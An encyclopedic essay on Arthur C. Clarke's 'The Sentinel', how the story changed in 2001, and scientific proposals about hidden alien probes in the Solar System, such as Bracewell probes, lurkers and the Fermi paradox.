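# Arthur C. Clarke's "The Sentinel" and the idea of an alien probe waiting in the Solar System

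## The story, its alarm, and what 2001 changed

"The Sentinel" is a science fiction short story by the British author Arthur C. Clarke. In it, explorers on the Moon find an ancient alien machine, spend twenty years breaking into it, and then suspect that they have alerted its makers. Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick later used the story as a starting point for the film and novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Scientists who ask whether alien machines might sit unnoticed in the Solar System often mention the story or *2001*.

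The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the conflict between arguments that alien civilizations should have reached us and the absence of any sign of them. A Bracewell probe, which the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960, is a robotic craft sent to another star to listen for a technological society there and talk with it. The physicist James Benford uses "lurker" to mean a hidden alien probe that observes Earth and may or may not answer a signal. The sentinel hypothesis is the broader idea that alien societies place monitoring machines near worlds where intelligence may develop.

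Clarke wrote the story over Christmas 1948 and entered it in a BBC competition. It did not place, and in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* (1972) he was still curious about which entry had beaten it. The story first appeared in spring 1951, as "Sentinel of Eternity", in the only issue of *10 Story Fantasy*, an American pulp magazine edited by Donald A. Wollheim. The magazine held thirteen stories despite its name, according to its entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, and is now remembered mostly for Clarke's. The shorter title dates from his collection *Expedition to Earth* (1953). Clarke did not claim to have been first with the theme, and he later realised that Jack London had used many of the same elements in "The Red One" (1918), according to the story's entry in The Encyclopedia of Stanley Kubrick.

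### The find in the Mare Crisium

In the late summer of 1996, the narrator, a geologist named Wilson, leads a party across the southern Mare Crisium, a dark lunar plain three hundred miles wide. While frying sausages in the tractor's cabin, he sees a metallic glitter on a ridge thirty miles to the west. Through a four-inch telescope, he can make out only that the object seems symmetrical and that the summit under it is curiously flat. His companions argue with him all morning, but he climbs the mountain anyway with his assistant, Louis Garnett, and hauls himself up the last fifty feet on a rope.

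At the top, Wilson finds a plateau about a hundred feet across, too smooth to be natural, and on it "a glittering, roughly pyramidal structure, twice as high as a man". Meteors have pitted the rock and dust lies inches deep, except within a wide circle around the pyramid. Wilson tosses a pebble towards the pyramid, and it hits an invisible dome and slides to the ground. He had thought that some extinct lunar people, perhaps no more advanced than the Egyptians, built the pyramid. Now he sees that it is a machine and that whatever protects it is still running. A little later, at the edge of the cliff, he also rejects the idea that a lunar people built it, because twenty years of exploration have found nothing on the Moon but a few degenerate plants, and a native civilization would have left more than one object behind.

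The humans need another twenty years to break through the shield, and they finally do it with "the savage might of atomic power". This wrecks the machine, and they cannot understand the fragments. They work out from the thickness of the dust on the plateau that the builders set the pyramid there before life had left the seas, when Earth was half its present age. On the modern figure of about 4.5 billion years, that would be a little over two billion years ago.

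Wilson's account of the machine's purpose is conjecture, which he introduces with the words "here is my guess". Nobody in the story picks up a transmission from the pyramid. Wilson infers the beacon and its listeners from the site, the age, the shield and the wreckage. One line in this passage varies between printings. In the magazine text, which the website Scraps from the Loft reproduces, and in the version in *Of Time and Stars* (1972), Wilson says that only Earth has ever been the home of intelligent life "in our Universe", which contradicts the theory he is about to offer. *The Lost Worlds of 2001* has "in our Solar System", which fits the theory.

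### Silence as the alarm

Wilson guesses that a lonely civilization went looking for company when the galaxy was young and few of its worlds had life. One of its ships, he supposes, reached the Solar System, and the crew judged that Earth would one day produce intelligence. They had countless other stars to visit and might never return, so they left a sentinel, one of millions, which transmitted continuously from then on. The signal meant only that no one had discovered the machine, and while it kept arriving, the listeners had no reason to turn their attention to Earth. The alarm is the end of the signal, which came when the humans blew the pyramid apart.

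Some burglar alarms work the same way. A current runs constantly through a wire, and a bell rings when an intruder cuts the wire. Wilson's comparison, that humanity has "set off the fire alarm", is less exact, because a fire alarm is silent until there is a fire.

Summaries often reverse the mechanism. The entry in The Encyclopedia of Stanley Kubrick, for example, describes a sentinel designed to signal once the human race had conquered space and reached the Moon. In the story, the pyramid stands in the open on a mountain top and, if Wilson's guess is right, signals until it is broken. The first Moon landing, decades before people destroy the pyramid with atomic power, has no effect on it. Neither does its discovery, when Wilson walks up and throws a stone at it. The signal is supposed to mean that nobody has found the pyramid, but it continues for two decades after Wilson does. The makers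 can learn from its silence only that somebody has broken their machine. They would never learn of a cautious species that found the pyramid and left it alone.

Wilson supposes that the makers put their machine on the Moon because they had no interest in "races still struggling up from savagery". Such people might have found it on Earth, but only a species that had crossed space could reach it on the Moon. He calls this a double challenge, because crossing space depends in turn on mastering atomic energy and surviving it.

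Clarke was writing three years after Hiroshima, when the link between rockets and reactors seemed natural. But Apollo reached the Moon on chemical fuel, so an unshielded pyramid would have proved less about its visitors than Wilson thinks. The shield makes up for that, since in the story only atomic power gets through it. It is still an odd test, because the makers would receive the same silence whether or not a species destroyed itself a decade after breaking the shield. The test also favors visitors willing to use atomic force on a device they do not understand.

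### The slab under the lunar surface

Kubrick agreed in early May 1964 that "The Sentinel" would make good material. Clarke recalled that in the first plan, the discovery of an alien artefact would be the climax of a series of adventures around the Solar System. By the end of that year's discussions, the discovery had moved to the opening. The short story could end with Wilson waiting, with no idea which part of the Milky Way to watch, but in the film the discovery now had to lead the characters somewhere.

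The monolith in *2001* is a black slab that its makers buried on the Moon, four million years ago in the film, and it gives off no signal while it is buried. In the novel, according to *Chapter 13* of the LitCharts study guide, the American official Heywood Floyd stands at the excavation at sunrise and reflects that this is the slab's first. He wonders whether it absorbs solar energy but dismisses the idea, because nobody would put a solar device underground. Electronic shrieks then burst into his earphones. Floyd was right to suspect sunlight, which cannot reach a buried slab unless somebody digs it up. Light falling on the slab is therefore good evidence that somebody has. If the diggers finish during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks, the alarm sounds at the next sunrise.

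In the film, the signal goes towards Jupiter, and a crewed ship follows it. WorldCat's description of the novel *2001* gives the target as Saturn and the slab's age as at least three million years. In both versions, the humans learn which way the signal went, which Wilson never does.

The change of trigger also removed half of the test, the need for atomic energy. Digging up the monolith takes only spaceflight and excavating equipment. Kubrick and Clarke had meant to follow the prehistoric prologue with a passage on the nuclear "balance of terror", showing American and Soviet bombs in orbit. The Encyclopedia of Stanley Kubrick notes that the final film contains no reference to it.

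The makers' role also changed. In "The Sentinel", they find Earth and other worlds empty or full of "crawling, mindless things", leave a machine, and go. Clarke's novel *2001* (1968) begins in Africa, where a slab of transparent crystal appears among starving man-apes, takes control of their bodies and drills them in tying knots and throwing stones at a target. The monolith on the Moon is therefore a way to check on a species the makers have already taught. Clarke traced some of this material to another of his stories, "Encounter at Dawn".

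### How each design fails

The pyramid signals continuously, while the monolith stays silent until sunlight reaches it, so a fault has opposite effects on the two alarms. If the pyramid breaks down, or a large meteor gets through its shield, the signal stops just as it would if someone had found it, and a distant listener gets a false alarm. If the monolith breaks down, it stays silent even when someone digs it up and the Sun shines on it, so its makers miss the discovery.

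False alarms would be a serious problem for a civilization with millions of pyramids, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one watched world in a hundred produces a species able to break its pyramid within two billion years. Each pyramid then has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹² per year of meeting such a species. If the average pyramid also fails by itself after two billion years, its yearly chance of failure is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times greater, and about ninety-nine out of a hundred silences will be breakdowns. For even half of the silences to be genuine, the average pyramid would have to last two hundred billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Other assumptions give other figures, but the rarer intelligence is, the more reliable the pyramids must be, and Wilson's theory assumes that intelligence is very rare. The makers could send someone to check. The story also gives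 the pyramid a shield that has kept off dust and meteors for two billion years, though it is unclear whether any real machine could survive that long on the Moon.

The pyramid's great advantage is that its makers know it is working as long as they can hear it. They could also stop listening for a century without missing the alarm, because the silence would still be there when they came back. With the monolith, somebody must be listening when the burst arrives. A dead monolith also looks the same as a working one, so its makers would never know to replace it.

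The monolith does better, however, on secrecy and energy use. A transmitter that runs for two billion years needs power throughout, and anyone in the right place can overhear it. Wilson's expedition carries radios, and people have explored the Moon for twenty years, yet the find surprises everyone. Clarke allows for this by suggesting that the mechanism may belong to "the technology of paraphysical forces", and a narrow beam pointed away from the Moon would also explain why nobody had detected the signal. The monolith needs energy for only one transmission, which the sunlight that triggers it might supply, and there is no signal to overhear before then. It could still give a false alarm if an impact stripped away the ground above it.

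An engineer could combine the two, with a routine signal to show that the machine works and a different one to announce a visitor. That would remove most of the confusion between breakdown and discovery, but the machine would still have to transmit endlessly, as the pyramid does.

### How long the wait would be

Wilson ends by saying that he does not think the wait will be long, but ordinary physics implies a long one unless the visitors start nearby. If the pyramid's signal travels at the speed of light, a listener 1,000 light years away will keep receiving it for 1,000 years after the machine is destroyed. A ship sent in response would take another 1,000 years to arrive at very nearly light speed, or 10,000 years at a tenth of light speed. To arrive within fifty years of the explosion, visitors would have to start from no more than 25 light years away, even at nearly light speed. The Milky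 Way is about 100,000 light years across, and Wilson imagines the emissaries coming from its "banked clouds of stars".

So Wilson's belief requires a listener close by or a signal faster than light. The paraphysical forces might provide such a signal, but his only evidence for them is the wreckage. Alternatively, "long" may mean long compared with two billion years, in which case he may be right, though nobody he knows will live to see it. *2001* largely avoids the difficulty by placing the signal's target inside the Solar System, since radio waves from the Moon reach Jupiter in under an hour.

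Wilson also cannot know what the visitors would want. "Perhaps they wish to help our infant civilization," he says, but he adds at once that they must be very old, and that "the old are often insanely jealous of the young". He has no evidence for either possibility, and the story ends before anyone comes. The writer J. B. Priestley, introducing *Of Time and Stars*, praised Clarke for not assuming that beings everywhere share human suspicion, fear and aggression. "The Sentinel", the last story in that volume, is less serene than this suggests. The sentinel's makers were lonely at first and hoped for company, but Wilson fears what they may have become since.

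### Budrys's complaint and Clarke's acorn

The critic and novelist Algis Budrys found the story infuriating. In his *Galaxy* book column of October 1967, he complained that a writer could earn a great reputation for profundity by repeating that the universe is wide and man is very small. He pointed out that people built the instruments that show how wide it is, and that "there is no evidence whatsoever that Man is that goddamned small". His complaint is a little unfair to Wilson's contemporaries, who break a shield that has held since before there was life on land. But they learn nothing from what is inside it, and the story ends with them waiting for their elders to arrive and judge them.

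Clarke was irritated by people who called "The Sentinel" the story on which *2001* is based. He wrote that it bore about as much relation to the film "as an acorn to the resultant full-grown oak", and that even this overstated the connection, because several other stories had also gone into the film. He noted that the glittering pyramid had become the black monolith and that the site had moved from the Mare Crisium to the crater Tycho. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction uses the wording he objected to. NASA, in a historical article on Clarke, uses "very loosely based", which is closer to his view. He was objecting to how much of the film people traced to the story, since in 1972 he had himself called it "the germ" of the film and reprinted it as an essential introduction to *2001*.

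Clarke writes in the novel's foreword that more and more people are asking about encounters with other species, "Why have such meetings not occurred already", given that humans are about to enter space themselves. This question later made both works useful to scientists. Clarke offers the book as one possible answer and reminds the reader that it is only fiction.

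## The probes that scientists proposed, and whether Clarke was their model

Bracewell published his proposal, *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, in *Nature* on May 28, 1960, nine years after "The Sentinel" first appeared in print. He was a critic of radio searches. In 1959, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested that advanced societies might be beaming signals at us at 1,420 megahertz. By April 1960, the astronomer Frank Drake was listening to two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. Bracewell (1960) doubted that anyone would be transmitting.

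### A thousand transmitters or a thousand probes

Drake's two stars are roughly 10 light years away. Bracewell argued that the nearest advanced society is probably at least ten times farther away, unless such societies are extremely common. About a thousand stars within 100 light years might support life, so we would not know which of them to listen to, and a society at that distance would not know which to signal.

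Drake had estimated that a transmitter needs at least a megawatt to span 10 light years. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the same equipment would need a hundred megawatts to span 100 light years, and a thousand such transmitters would need a hundred gigawatts. Their owners would have to run them for many years without knowing whether anyone was there to hear. The N.Z. Press Association reported in *Astronomer Thinks Message Waiting* (1960), drawing on Bracewell's interview with the *New York Times*, that a society that began signaling to Earth early in the planet's history would have gone about four billion years without a reply.

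Bracewell thought such a society would do better to send a modest probe to each of the thousand stars. The probe would circle the star at a distance where temperatures suit life, draw its power from starlight and carry armor against meteorites and radiation. With the same power and antenna, a transmitter as far from us as the Sun produces a signal about forty trillion times stronger than one 100 light years away. People on the planet would also not have to guess which star or frequency to listen to.

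Bracewell's comparison is incomplete because he did not estimate the cost of a thousand interstellar launches. In *Interstellar Probes*, the researcher Robert Freitas (1980) later tried to fill this gap by calculating how much information each method could deliver for a given amount of energy if both worked at the limits of physics. Radio delivered ten or a hundred times as much, but he thought the difference would hardly matter to a society that could use a star's entire energy output.

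The probe would first listen for radio signals from the planet. Any signal it picked up would have to be on a frequency that can pass through the upper atmosphere, and somebody on the ground would probably have a receiver tuned to it. The probe would repeat the signal on the same frequency, so that people would hear their own broadcast come back seconds or minutes late. If they sent the echo back, the probe would register that they had noticed it. It would then run tests to rule out an accident and find out how sensitive their receivers were, and begin its message. From time to time it would check that it had not set below their horizon. Bracewell guessed that the message might open with a television picture of a constellation.

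He also described a simpler probe that would only listen for artificial radio signals and report home. If one had already detected us, he wrote, it could have sent its report several decades ago, and a more sophisticated mission might follow. This part of the paper is closest to Clarke's story, because it has an unnoticed machine, an alarm and makers who may come later. But Bracewell preferred a probe that could converse, because interstellar journeys take so long that the sender might as well put a computer and a large store of information on the first one.

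### How long a society must last

Bracewell wanted to know whether an advanced society was likely to be within reach. He assumed that the galaxy has 10¹⁰ stars that might support life and that each takes 5 billion years, on average, to produce one advanced society. Two new societies then appear in the galaxy each year. If they die out at the same rate, the number in existence at any time is twice their average lifetime in years.

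Bracewell worked through two cases. If there were ten million societies, there would be one for every thousand likely stars, the nearest would be about 100 light years away, and they would last 5 million years on average. That would leave ample time to explore the thousand stars in range and set up a chain of communication. If there were one thousand societies, there would be one for every ten million likely stars, the nearest would be 2,000 light years away, and they would last 500 years on average. Bracewell thought this too short for interstellar traffic. Even a radio signal would take four times the average lifetime to reach the nearest neighbor.

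Bracewell added that a few societies might still have become almost permanent and found one another, though he could not say whether they would care about newcomers who usually "burnt themselves out" before anyone could reach them. In his later book *The Galactic Club* (1974), he suggests that a journey of 10,000 years might be reasonable, which is twenty times as long as 500 years but a small part of 5 million. A reader quotes the passage at Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight.

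The calculation is clear, but its inputs are weak. Bracewell took the 5 billion years from the only case he knew, our own, and chose the two populations as illustrations. The lifetimes follow from those choices, so they are not evidence about how long societies last.

### The echoes of the 1920s

Bracewell knew of one case of delayed echoes. In 1927, the radio amateur Jørgen Hals heard echoes of a Dutch shortwave station and reported them to the Norwegian physicist Carl Størmer, who investigated them with the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol. Some arrived as much as 15 seconds late. A radio signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so these were not simple reflections from its surface. Bracewell noted in his paper that nobody had explained the echoes, but he told the *New York Times* that a probe was an unlikely, though not impossible, source.

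Duncan Lunan, a Scottish science writer, went much further in the early 1970s. Time's *Message from a Star* describes an article in which he translated the echoes into a message from the sixth planet of the double star Epsilon Boötis. According to the message, the probe was in the Moon's orbit, where Lunan thought it might have waited for thousands of years. A probe there would have to hold each signal for several seconds before returning it, so the length of the delay could carry information.

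James Benford prefers a natural explanation. In *Looking for Lurkers* (2019), he attributes the echoes to the way radio waves travel through the magnetosphere, the region dominated by Earth's magnetic field. The best understood mechanism, he writes, is ducting, in which channels in the magnetosphere guide the waves. Some puzzle remains, because light covers 4.5 million kilometers in 15 seconds, so waves delayed that long would have to make many trips or travel unusually slowly. A 2026 Centauri Dreams essay on Bracewell's paper describes Lunan's claim as refuted and the echoes as still enigmatic. An unexplained delay is poor evidence that a probe came from the constellation Boötes.

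### Sagan's ships and the base on the Moon

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, cited Bracewell but was more interested in ships with crews. He estimated that a new technical civilization appears in the galaxy every ten years, a twentieth of Bracewell's rate. He supposed that a few percent of civilizations avoid destroying themselves and then last for hundreds of millions of years, which brings the average lifetime to about 10 million years and the number now in existence to about a million. His total, like Bracewell's, depends heavily on the lifetime, and he admitted that there was no known example from which to estimate it.

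Sagan then supposed that each of these civilizations launches one ship a year and that each ship makes at least one contact. A million visits a year, spread over the galaxy's roughly 10¹¹ stars, would bring a ship to each star about once every 100,000 years. The civilizations would pool what they learned and return more often to promising places, so a planet with intelligent life might receive a visit every 10,000 years and a technical civilization every 1,000.

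Sagan estimated that Earth had received perhaps 10,000 visits over geological time. Dividing the planet's age by 100,000 years gives about 45,000, but he was working in powers of ten. The crews he imagined had to travel at nearly the speed of light to complete their journeys within a lifetime, and he hoped to propel them with a ramjet that collected interstellar hydrogen through an intake some 2,000 kilometers in radius. But the frequency of visits does not depend on that speed, because slow robotic craft launched once a year would eventually arrive once a year too.

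Sagan thought that visitors sending so many expeditions might keep a base in the Solar System, possibly an automatic one, to provide continuity from one to the next. On Earth, weather would wear it down and the inhabitants might find it and interfere. He therefore suggested the Moon, and asked people studying the coming spacecraft photographs, particularly those of the far side, to keep the possibility in mind.

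The makers of Clarke's pyramid also chose the Moon, but for nearly the opposite reason. In Wilson's theory, they want the inhabitants of Earth to reach the pyramid once they are able to, while Sagan's visitors want to keep Earth's inhabitants away from their base. Wilson also supposes that the makers left a machine because they might never come back. Sagan's visitors have less need of an alarm, because another ship will come within about 10,000 years whatever happens on Earth.

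### Clarke in the scientists' footnotes

Neither Bracewell nor Sagan lists Clarke in his references. This means little in Bracewell's case, because his short list covers only astronomy and radio. Sagan's 41 references range more widely and include a book about dolphins and a translation of an apocryphal account of a journey to heaven, so a short story would not have looked very strange among them. Still, scientists do not cite everything they have read, so either man could have known "The Sentinel".

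A better reason to doubt that Clarke was Bracewell's model is that Bracewell could have reached his proposal without one. He begins with the cost of transmitters and derives the probe's orbit, power supply and echoes from the problem of attracting a radio listener's attention, and his plan does not involve the Moon.

Later acknowledgments would not settle the matter either. Sagan expanded a book by the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii into *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), and Bracewell published *The Galactic Club* in 1974, when *2001* had been famous for six years. A mention of Clarke in either book would show that its author knew Clarke's work by then, but not that he had drawn on it in 1960 or 1963.

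The evidence that Clarke read the scientists is clearer. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, in January 1968, he called Shklovskii and Sagan's book fascinating and discussed the Babylonian seals it reproduces, which some people took to show meetings between humans and aliens. He thought it foolish to accept such pictures as proof and wanted alien hardware instead. He wrote that in "The Sentinel" he had suggested the best place to look for it was "a relatively stable and changeless world such as the Moon".

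This account leaves out the test of spaceflight and the alarm, and makes the story sound more like Sagan's advice to search the lunar photographs. Clarke also wrote that Kubrick had used the story "as the basis" of *2001*, a description that later irritated him.

Scientists who wrote about lunar artifacts after 1968 tended to cite *2001* instead of the story. Davies and Wagner (2013), in *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, give Clarke as an example of a "persistent science fiction theme" and cite the novel, which they misdate to 1965. They also suggest that recent visitors might have left a message near a landmark such as the crater Tycho, where Clarke and Kubrick buried the monolith, but they do not make the connection. Benford (2021), in *A Drake Equation for Alien Artifacts*, calls *2001* "another pioneering work on this concept". This description is generous, since the novel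 came out eight years after Bracewell's paper, and it leaves out "The Sentinel", which preceded that paper by nine years.

### Who proposed the sentinel hypothesis

Clarke's influence is easier to see in the term "sentinel hypothesis". Benford credits the hypothesis to Bracewell, citing his 1960 paper, and explains that a robotic sentinel might make contact once a species reached a threshold "such as large-scale radio communication or interplanetary flight". But Bracewell does not use the word "sentinel" in that paper, and his probe responds only to radio. The spaceflight threshold is in Clarke's story, where the pyramid is placed so that only a species that can cross space will reach it.

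David Darling's encyclopedia entry *sentinel hypothesis* defines the term in almost the same words. Darling, a science writer, says that Clarke used the idea in his story, and credits Bracewell only with a specific strategy for monitoring other stars. The entry is undated, so the shared wording does not show who wrote it first, and neither author says who coined the term. Probably someone combined the name and the spaceflight threshold from Clarke with the radio threshold and the conversation from Bracewell, and Benford then credited all of it to Bracewell. Freitas had been more careful in 1980, when he wrote that Bracewell was the first to suggest such strategies "in the modern scientific literature", which does not rule out Clarke's story as an earlier source.

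### A machine that can hold a conversation

If Wilson is right, the pyramid needs no intelligence, and a beacon with a very durable power supply could do its job. The monolith on the Moon needs little more than a light-sensitive switch. Bracewell's simplest probe has to distinguish artificial radio signals from natural noise, which it can do by looking for signals confined to a narrow range of frequencies. To echo them, it needs only a recorder. Delivering its message is harder, because the probe must teach strangers its language, or learn theirs, and understand their answers.

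Bracewell treated this as a detail. He suggested transmitting a pictorial dictionary and expected no problems once the two sides were in contact. Sagan was less confident about teaching by radio, since two species that had evolved separately for billions of years would think very differently. But he was considering exchanges between distant stars, in which a question and its answer could take more than a thousand years. A probe in the Solar System could correct a misunderstanding within minutes or hours. It would have to recognize the misunderstanding by itself, though, because its makers would be too far away to help.

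Later authors therefore give the probe artificial intelligence. Darling, in *Bracewell probes*, says that the original plan called for "a high degree" of it, and Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, put it at human level or above. In 1960 Bracewell wrote of "a complex computer", so both descriptions go beyond his words, though they fit the task he set. Hein and Baxter also quote another passage, in which Bracewell imagines a probe that might write poetry or discuss philosophy. It might choose a single organization, such as NASA, to speak through, to avoid provoking rivalries on the planet.

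Bracewell supposed that a probe's computer could be no larger than a human head. Hein and Baxter projected that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons if humans built it in the 2050s. Building a thousand of these would be a much larger undertaking than Bracewell had in mind, although an older civilization might make them lighter.

Hein and Baxter use "Ambassador" for a probe that can handle a first meeting. They compare its long wait to that of the monoliths in *2001*, but the probe and the monoliths have little else in common. HAL 9000, the computer on the human ship, fits their description better than any other machine in *2001*, since it has orders to continue the contact mission if the crew cannot.

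Clarke later wrote about an alien probe that talks. In his novel *The Fountains of Paradise* (1979), a craft that humans call Starglider enters the Solar System in the 2060s after a journey of 60,000 years from a red dwarf star 52 light years away. It has already learned several thousand words of English and Chinese from broadcasts. Humans spend about fifty minutes sending it two large dictionaries and an encyclopedia, and it then falls silent for almost four hours. After that, according to the passages in Centauri Dreams' *Talking to Starglider* (2023), it can nearly always pass the Turing test, meaning that people cannot tell its messages from those of an intelligent human, though it still understands little of Keats and Shakespeare.

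Starglider ranks civilizations by their technology on a scale that runs from stone tools to the complete conversion of matter into energy. It confirms that there is a higher category but refuses to describe it, because it is not allowed to explain a superior culture's technology to an inferior one. It is more open about religion, and rebuts the arguments of Thomas Aquinas after a university philosophy department transmits his *Summa Theologica*. Hein and Baxter wonder whether the probe means to change human culture while appearing only to exchange information.

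They call Starglider "a kind of cut-price Bracewell probe" because it passes through the Solar System and goes on to Tau Ceti, whereas the probe Bracewell proposed in 1960 would settle into orbit and wait. Darling reports that Bracewell later decided a passing visit would be enough, because a probe that does not have to brake can be smaller and much cheaper. Starglider resembles Bracewell's proposal far more closely than the pyramid does, but it appeared nineteen years after his paper, so if either man borrowed the idea of a talking probe, it was Clarke.

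## Whether a hidden probe would answer the Fermi paradox

Bracewell proposed his probe as a way for societies to make contact. In the 1980s, Freitas used the idea of such probes to answer people who argued that the galaxy has no other societies.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astrophysicist Michael Hart considered whether aliens are absent only because none have had time to get here. He began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He then imagined colonists who travel at a tenth of the speed of light and found colonies that send out their own colonists. Without pauses, they would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. For lack of time to explain their absence, the first starfaring species must have appeared less than 2 million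 years before us, in a galaxy about 10 billion years old. Hart thought this too great a coincidence.

The physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines in 1980, and restated his case in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007). A probe with a human-level computer and rockets like ours could reach the nearest star in 40,000 years, build copies of itself from asteroids and send them onward. Every star system in the galaxy would have a probe within 100 million years, and the civilization that started the process would pay for only one. Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* suggests that "Hart-Tipler argument" would be a fairer name for the paradox. In premises, it runs:

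1. If other civilizations had arisen in the galaxy, they or their self-copying probes would be in the Solar System by now.
2. Neither they nor their probes are here.
3. Therefore, no other civilization has arisen.

### Freitas and the second premise

A single lurker would make the second premise false. It would not contradict Hart's Fact A, which is about beings on Earth rather than machines on the Moon. The lurker is therefore a better answer to Tipler than to Hart.

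The biologist Leonard Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, summarized Tipler as saying that the galaxy would be so full of machines "that we could not have missed them". Freitas (1983), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, replied that we could easily have missed them. He expected a probe to be 1 to 10 meters across, large enough to carry an antenna and survive small meteorites. The best telescopes of the time could have detected a shiny 10-meter object only if it was no farther away than the Sun, faced the right way and kept still. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), he estimated that 99.96% of the Solar System's surface area and 99.999% of its orbital space had not been examined closely enough to find a probe. Spacecraft have since mapped the Moon far better, but most of that orbital space is still unsearched.

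We also might not notice that a probe had copied itself in the Solar System. Freitas assumed that each probe weighs 10 million tons when fully fueled and makes ten copies. Those copies would use up one asteroid about 400 meters wide.

He also called the whole argument a logical fallacy because its premises are only probable. That goes too far, because if probes would very probably be here and we would very probably have seen them, then seeing none is a good reason to doubt that anyone sent them. His stronger point is that we have hardly looked for probes.

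### One visit or constant surveillance

In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) names "The Sentinel" as an early version of the idea of searching the Solar System for artifacts. The story also contains a possible reply to Hart and Tipler, since its aliens pass through once, long ago, and leave a machine that takes few resources to build instead of a colony.

Hart considered an ancient visit and found it insufficient, because it would not explain why nobody else came later and stayed. Wilson's theory partly explains this by supposing that intelligence was rare when the galaxy was young. It does not explain why the sentinel's makers, who could reach millions of worlds, settled none of the nearby ones in the two billion years that followed.

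The claim that somebody left a machine here is also much weaker than the claim that somebody is watching us. Clarke's pyramid does not observe Earth. Constant surveillance would require working sensors, a working power supply, and probably someone to receive the reports. A lurker that broke down a billion years ago would refute the second premise as well as a working one would, but its makers might be extinct.

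### The arithmetic of an unfinished search

Suppose that we give a probability *p* to there being a probe in some region, and then search a fraction *c* of its possible hiding places without finding one. If every hiding place was equally likely and the search could not have overlooked a probe, the new probability is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

The top of the fraction is the chance that a probe is there and we missed it. The bottom is the chance of finding nothing, whether or not there is a probe. If *p* is 0.1, finding nothing in 1% of the hiding places lowers the chance that a probe is there only to 0.099, while finding nothing in 90% of them lowers it to 0.011.

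In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) used an equivalent formula to calculate how confident we can be that various places contain no probe. They started from even odds. They estimated that people had searched 70% to 100% of Earth well enough to find a probe of 1 to 10 meters, which makes us at least 75% confident that Earth has none. They estimated that people had searched at most half of the Moon, which gives a confidence of at most about 65%, and at most a tenth of Mars, which gives about 50%. In the asteroid belt and beyond, the fraction searched was a thousandth or less, so the searches had left the odds practically unchanged.

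Even odds are a generous starting point. If we gave them independently to Earth, the Moon, Mars and the asteroid belt, the chance of a probe in at least one of the four would be 94% before anyone had looked. The searched fractions are more useful, although they may also overstate how thorough the searches have been. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a 10-meter satellite and a 10-meter boulder would look much alike in a picture from lunar orbit. If cameras covered every hiding place but the people checking the pictures would recognize only one probe in five, *c* would be 0.2, and a search that found nothing would lower a starting probability of 0.1 only to 0.082.

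### Benford's equation

The formula does not tell us what *p* should be. Benford approaches that question by adapting the Drake equation, in which Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying the rate at which they arise by the time they last. Benford's version for lurkers can be written as

*N* = *R* × *f* × *T*.

*N* is the number of lurkers in the Solar System. *R* is the number of radio-capable civilizations that arise in the galaxy each year. To get *R*, multiply the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each, and the fractions of those on which life, intelligence and radio technology develop. *f* is the fraction of these civilizations that also build and launch interstellar probes, and *T* is the time a probe could remain here. For the Moon, Benford sets *T* at 0.65 to 2.5 billion years, which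 is how long life has been evident in Earth's atmosphere. For a co-orbital object, a small body that circles the Sun in step with Earth, he uses about 330,000 years.

Taken alone, the equation gives absurdly high numbers. If one civilization arises each year, one in a hundred launches probes, and *T* is a billion years, there should be ten million lurkers on the Moon. The equation has no term for the chance that a civilization would choose our star.

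Benford mainly uses it to compare searching for lurkers with listening for radio beacons, and here he does allow for distance. He multiplies three ratios of probes to beacons: the fraction of civilizations that send them, how long they last, and the volume of space they can cover. In one case, a probe stays on a co-orbital object for about a thousand times as long as a beacon transmits, but comes from only 10 light years away, while the beacon can be 100 light years away. The volume ratio is then a thousandth, so the two strategies are equally promising. If probes are a hundred times rarer than beacons because they cost more, listening is a hundred times more promising. For the Moon, the same assumptions give a result between a tenth and a hundred, where values above one favor searching for lurkers. The result depends almost entirely on guesses about what aliens would do.

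### The missing settlers

A lurker on the Moon would not explain why nobody has colonized Earth. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation that needs no lurker, because they reject the first premise. They modeled settlers who can reach only nearby stars, who find only some systems suitable, and whose settlements eventually die out. Stars move relative to one another and carry settlements with them, so settlers with even slow ships would spread across the galaxy within 300 million years. But the fraction of suitable systems occupied at any one time levels off at 1 − *L*/*S*, where *L* is the average time a settlement needs to send a ship to another suitable system and *S* is how long a settlement lasts. If settlements last a million years and need 800,000 to send a ship, a fifth of the suitable systems are occupied at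 any one time.

A system could therefore stay empty for a long time in a settled galaxy. In one case, where settlements lasted a million years and 3% of systems were suitable, the chance that Earth had received no settlers for at least a million years was about 10%. In a simulation where settlements survived only in a few clusters, that chance was about 89% for a system outside the clusters.

But a million years is very short compared with the age of Earth. If the 89% applied separately to each million years, the chance of no settlers in 100 million years would be about one in 100,000. The model mostly explains why nobody is here now, and allows for earlier settlers whose traces geology has erased. If those settlers also went to the Moon, their equipment may have lasted longer there, because the Moon has no weather or moving plates. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also allow that settlers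 might avoid planets that already have life, in which case Earth may never have had settlers.

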